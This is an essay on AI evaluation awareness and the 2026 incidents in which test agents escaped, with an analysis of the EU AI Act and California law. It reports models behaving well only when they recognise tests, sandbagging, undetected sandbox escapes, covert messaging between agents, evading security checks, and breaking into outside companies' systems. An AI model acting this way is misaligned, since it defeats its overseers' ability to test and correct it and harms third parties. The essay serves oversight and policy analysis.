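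AISI and Anthropic both found in tests that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. They disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Customers will benefit too if the cause is training, but they may not if the models behaved better because they recognised they were being tested.

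### How 500 tests can miss a 5 per cent problem

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real cases but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96 per cent of tests. The testers will then observe misbehaviour at a rate of

5% × (1 − 0.96) = 0.2%

The chance that 500 tests show no failure at all is

0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

So more than a third of the time, the developer would have a perfect record to show the inspector. Using the 3/n formula, the inspector would infer from 500 clean results that the failure rate is below 0.6 per cent, which is about an eighth of the true rate. The developer needs about 1,500 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 59 if the model recognised no tests.

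The 96 per cent in this example comes from the AISI finding, but the assumption that the model always acts on its suspicion is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the model changed its behaviour in only a tenth of the tests it recognised, the observed failure rate would be 4.5 per cent, and 500 tests would show about 23 failures. The inspector would then have a fairly accurate picture, even though the model usually suspected it was being tested.

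It also matters how often the model suspects it is being tested during ordinary work. A model that always suspected a test, and behaved well each time, would rarely harm a real customer. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real use. OpenAI added a related warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

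### How road tests caught Volkswagen

Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Laboratories used to measure a car's emissions by running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected this test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

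The cars had passed every official laboratory test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. The differences from the laboratory results were too large to explain away. The researchers had not set out to find fraud, and they did not need to know that the software existed, because they measured the same pollutant outside the test conditions it was designed to detect.

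After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its diesel models for the following year. The European Union added road tests to its approval procedure in 2017. An AI regulator would likewise need measurements from ordinary use and some power over the developer's next model.

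The comparison has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Instruments can measure the few known gases in exhaust, but an AI system that successfully deceives its users leaves no such trace. A capable model might also recognise a disguised test, while Volkswagen's software looked for one fixed procedure.

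### Partial remedies

Testers can make their tests harder to recognise. UK AISI built software that imitates a coding agent's working environment inside an AI company, and found that models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often than in Petri, the open-source testing tool it was based on. In the invented example, reducing recognition from 96 to 50 per cent would raise the observed rate of misbehaviour from 0.2 to 2.5 per cent, so the developer could expect about 12 failures in 500 tests. But testers have to keep improving the imitation as models get better at detecting its flaws.

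The nearest equivalent of driving a car on the road is monitoring models in actual use. Developers commonly have one AI model review the actions of another, and sometimes its written reasoning as well. Even a mediocre monitor can help. If the model in the example carried out 10,000 real tasks, it would misbehave in 500, and a monitor that caught a tenth of those would find 50. The developer's 500 tests would probably find one or none. But some harm would already have happened by then, so monitoring works better for frequent small failures than for a single escape.

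Monitoring is also becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI tested could solve only problems that would take the student at most 6 minutes.

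In another experiment AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made. The figure for earlier models was below 15 per cent. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers still have a poor understanding of the limits of many monitoring techniques.

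Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could reveal signs of test awareness that don't appear in the model's written output. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. AISI found that probes detected sandbagging well in small models, even on difficult tasks where monitors that read only the text did worse. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Researchers can also suppress the internal signs of awareness and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, test awareness was part of the reason it originally passed. An inspector could ask for both results without understanding the method in detail, though an unchanged result might mean only that the researchers had suppressed the wrong thing.

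Outside evaluators can repeat a developer's tests and try different ones if they have enough access. Apollo Research (2026), a safety organisation that tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings, because the model may not reveal in its writing that it is aware of being tested. It warns that without this access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

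Evaluators have often had much less. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied only on that report and that Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expected different terms in future. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can find weak arguments in it, but they cannot detect when a model recognised a test and the developer misread the result.

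The developer may also decide whether an evaluator sees the model at all. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, and so had missed the period when Anthropic could still have changed the safeguards. AISI did receive Mythos 5.2 early, which is how it found the 96 per cent.

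## The 2026 agent escapes and the AI Act's research exemption

Tests that developers run before releasing a model can themselves cause harm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of outside organisations. The European Commission's enquiries into the two companies are the first test of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules clearly cover loss of control and cyberattacks, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply while a developer is still testing a model.

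### How the agents got out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Each had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Stuck agents found security flaws in a service inside the test environment and used them to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. They then looked for the answers elsewhere, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

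An internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on sale, also took part. OpenAI (2026) added on 28 July that it had never intended to release the research model. OpenAI ran both models without the usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. It later found that its standard customer setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this evaluation.

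OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which erased the messages. Those leading the work did not understand what the agents had been doing, and agents soon set up a new message board. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

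The announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them with internet access, although Anthropic had told them they had none. They mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

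The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company's systems. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but persuaded itself it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is fair for the research model but too lenient on Opus 4.7.

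Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An inspector who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything, so these intrusions might never have been discovered if Anthropic had not looked.

### From disclosure to an EU enquiry

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. But as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains, the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. It can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

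By 9 September the Commission had asked selected developers, whom it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation into the escapes. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that the Commission asked in its first requests whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

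In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

OpenAI has also sent the Commission an incident report about a separate case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how the company's agents took over a disused German-language website for two months and used it to pass messages to each other in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI's filing does not establish whether the Act required it, since a company may report an incident as a precaution. The Commission has made precautionary reporting easier by stating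 that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

### What the Act leaves out before release

The Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also applies to companies that sell an AI system or put one into service, which means supplying it for first use. An AI system is a model together with the software that makes it usable.

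Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. This exclusion is the companies' best defence. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing with rogue agent escapes". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. That seems right, because companies supply systems deliberately, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained.

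The research exemption in Article 2(8) does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Act still covers such testing. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* suggests that, for medical AI, technical checks unrelated to a system's clinical purpose may still count as development. An official could argue that OpenAI's test became a real-world one as soon as the agents attacked a real company. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic set out to run such a trial. Anthropic's test environment had a live internet connection, but the company did not know about it.

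Article 3(63) of the Act also excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI's research model fits this exclusion well, and if the law does not regard it as a general-purpose model, the systemic-risk duties cannot apply to it. The exclusion does not cover a model already on the market, so the law may treat two agents in the same incident differently. GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the break-ins and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. Anthropic has released both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and its position may depend on whether each attack came before or after the model's release.

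A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, gave a broader interpretation in which the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for making somebody responsible, but it describes the Act's requirements less well. A developer's duties begin when it places a model on the market, not when the model affects the market. The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention effects on the market, but it determines which risks a developer must assess, not when the Act starts to apply.

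### Whether internal use counts as release

The Commission could instead argue that the companies had already deployed their models internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, uses "internal deployment" to mean that a developer makes a model or system available only within the company. This can last a long time. GPT-4, for example, was in use inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. The Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, but Pistillo finds four arguments that it is covered:

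1. The definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an agent to its staff in Dublin may have done this.
2. A company can place something on the market without selling it. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give use in internal processes as an example.
3. The Act covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system under their own authority, which could include a developer's European office.
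4. It also covers a system outside the EU if somebody uses its output inside the EU. An American developer might run an agent in California and send the results to researchers in Paris.

Pistillo has some doubts about the second argument, because people do not normally call giving a tool to colleagues "placing it on the market". The first argument is closer to the Act's wording, but it concerns systems, while the duties on systemic risk concern models. A developer could therefore reply that a model used only by its staff has never been placed on the market.

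Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers do this with most models they use internally, since a model needs other software before it can do much. Without this reading, the Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems but leave out its most capable ones. However, a recital imposes no duty by itself, and this one also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

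The next objection rests on Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because another recital distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which gives lighter treatment to scientific research done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. On this analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not an agent that helps to build the company's next product.

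Size is an imperfect test, as Pistillo admits, because the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. Purpose is also hard to use as a test, because a scientific discovery may later improve a product. The requirement of controlled conditions is more useful for judging the events of July. Chemicals law treats chemists more lightly partly because the substance stays in the laboratory. By the same reasoning, a developer would lose the exemption if its agents got out. This would give the Commission's virus comparison some legal basis, though a court might refuse to interpret an AI law through a chemicals law.

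Article 2(8) remains the greatest obstacle. Pistillo accepts that it exempts work before any deployment, whether internal or public. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability to decide what safeguards they needed, which is testing in the ordinary sense. So even if all four arguments succeeded, the evaluation of the research model could still be exempt, unless OpenAI had already given that model to its staff for other work. If a developer never releases or deploys a model, all its tests take place "before" release, so the exemption covers every one of them.

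### The case for a failed risk assessment

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, despite the research exemption. This argument is strongest if it starts from a model already on the market, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risk, and Pistillo notes that under the Code of Practice this duty covers the model's whole life, including development before release.

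Suppose OpenAI's assessment of Sol assumed that its test environments would confine an agent with Sol's abilities. The escape showed this assumption was wrong, and OpenAI had evidence against it from late May. The research model was comparable in scale to Sol, so its behaviour would be evidence about Sol even if the Act did not cover the research model.

The Act also requires developers to protect their released models and the infrastructure those models depend on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If that infrastructure also held released models, the security duty would apply regardless of the agents' legal status. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or its products.

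OpenAI can reply that even a careful assessment can be wrong. It had tested the environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. The warnings in May and June weaken this defence. Anthropic could have found its open internet connection with an ordinary check, but that mistake is weaker evidence that the company had misjudged its models.

Both companies could also object that the Commission is using duties about released models to regulate tests that the Act exempts. They might add that the escapes happened before the Commission had the power to impose fines. The argument about timing would be weaker if a company had left a faulty assessment uncorrected after 2 August.

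### Why naming the hazard was not enough

The Code lists loss of control and cyber offence as specified risks, so the hazard was named, and the escapes were good evidence that the models were capable of it. The doubt is about when the Act begins to apply. Like product safety law, it mostly applies from the point of sale, but an agent that can hack may endanger strangers during its first test.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the gap is structural because developers run their most demanding tests before a model reaches the market. Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty and that the public knows about it only because the companies chose to disclose it.

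A research exemption makes sense because a company that faced paperwork and fines over each test might run fewer tests or choose easier ones. The exemption also protects university researchers, who rarely have compliance departments. But a law could let developers choose their tests and still require them to contain the models and report escapes.

OpenAI's own changes suggest what such a law might require. The company now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI had this kind of monitoring before the incident but did not use it on these evaluations. It estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

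Küsters wants the Commission to explain, through the Code or guidance, how companies should report serious incidents that occur in tests before release. Aviation offers a precedent, because independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. Guidance would be quicker than legislation, but it could not override Article 2(8). If a company refused to report and the courts agreed that the exemption applied, legislators would have to amend the Act to require it.

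### The same facts under California law

California's *SB 53* expressly covers a developer's internal use of its models, so OpenAI could not avoid it by keeping the research model off the market. But as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth kind, which concerns deception, could apply.

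In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because the agents might just have been trying every available way to finish their tasks. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. The Next Web reports that an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

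The exclusion for evaluations designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, since this one tested hacking. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubt that a breach with no injuries and limited financial damage is close enough to the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. But a prosecutor could quote OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. Anthropic's incidents fit the entry less well, because its models mostly treated their actions as part of the task the company had given them.

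If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would have known that an AI agent had attacked it, but neither California nor the EU would clearly have required OpenAI to disclose that the agent was its own. California's law applies before release but usually requires an injury. The EU's Code has no such requirement, but it may not apply before release. A report under California's law could also have left out the warnings OpenAI received in May and June.

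Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until they have the information a report is meant to provide. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or show that a safeguard has failed. The escapes meet all three criteria. Their rule would produce more reports, but the law could allow companies to send a brief notice first and the details later, or to combine less urgent incidents in a periodic report.

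Older laws may apply to the escapes without any of these conditions. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers. Hacking laws apply whether or not a product is on sale, and they don't require catastrophic damage. But they generally require that someone acted knowingly, which is hard to prove when no human told the agents to attack.
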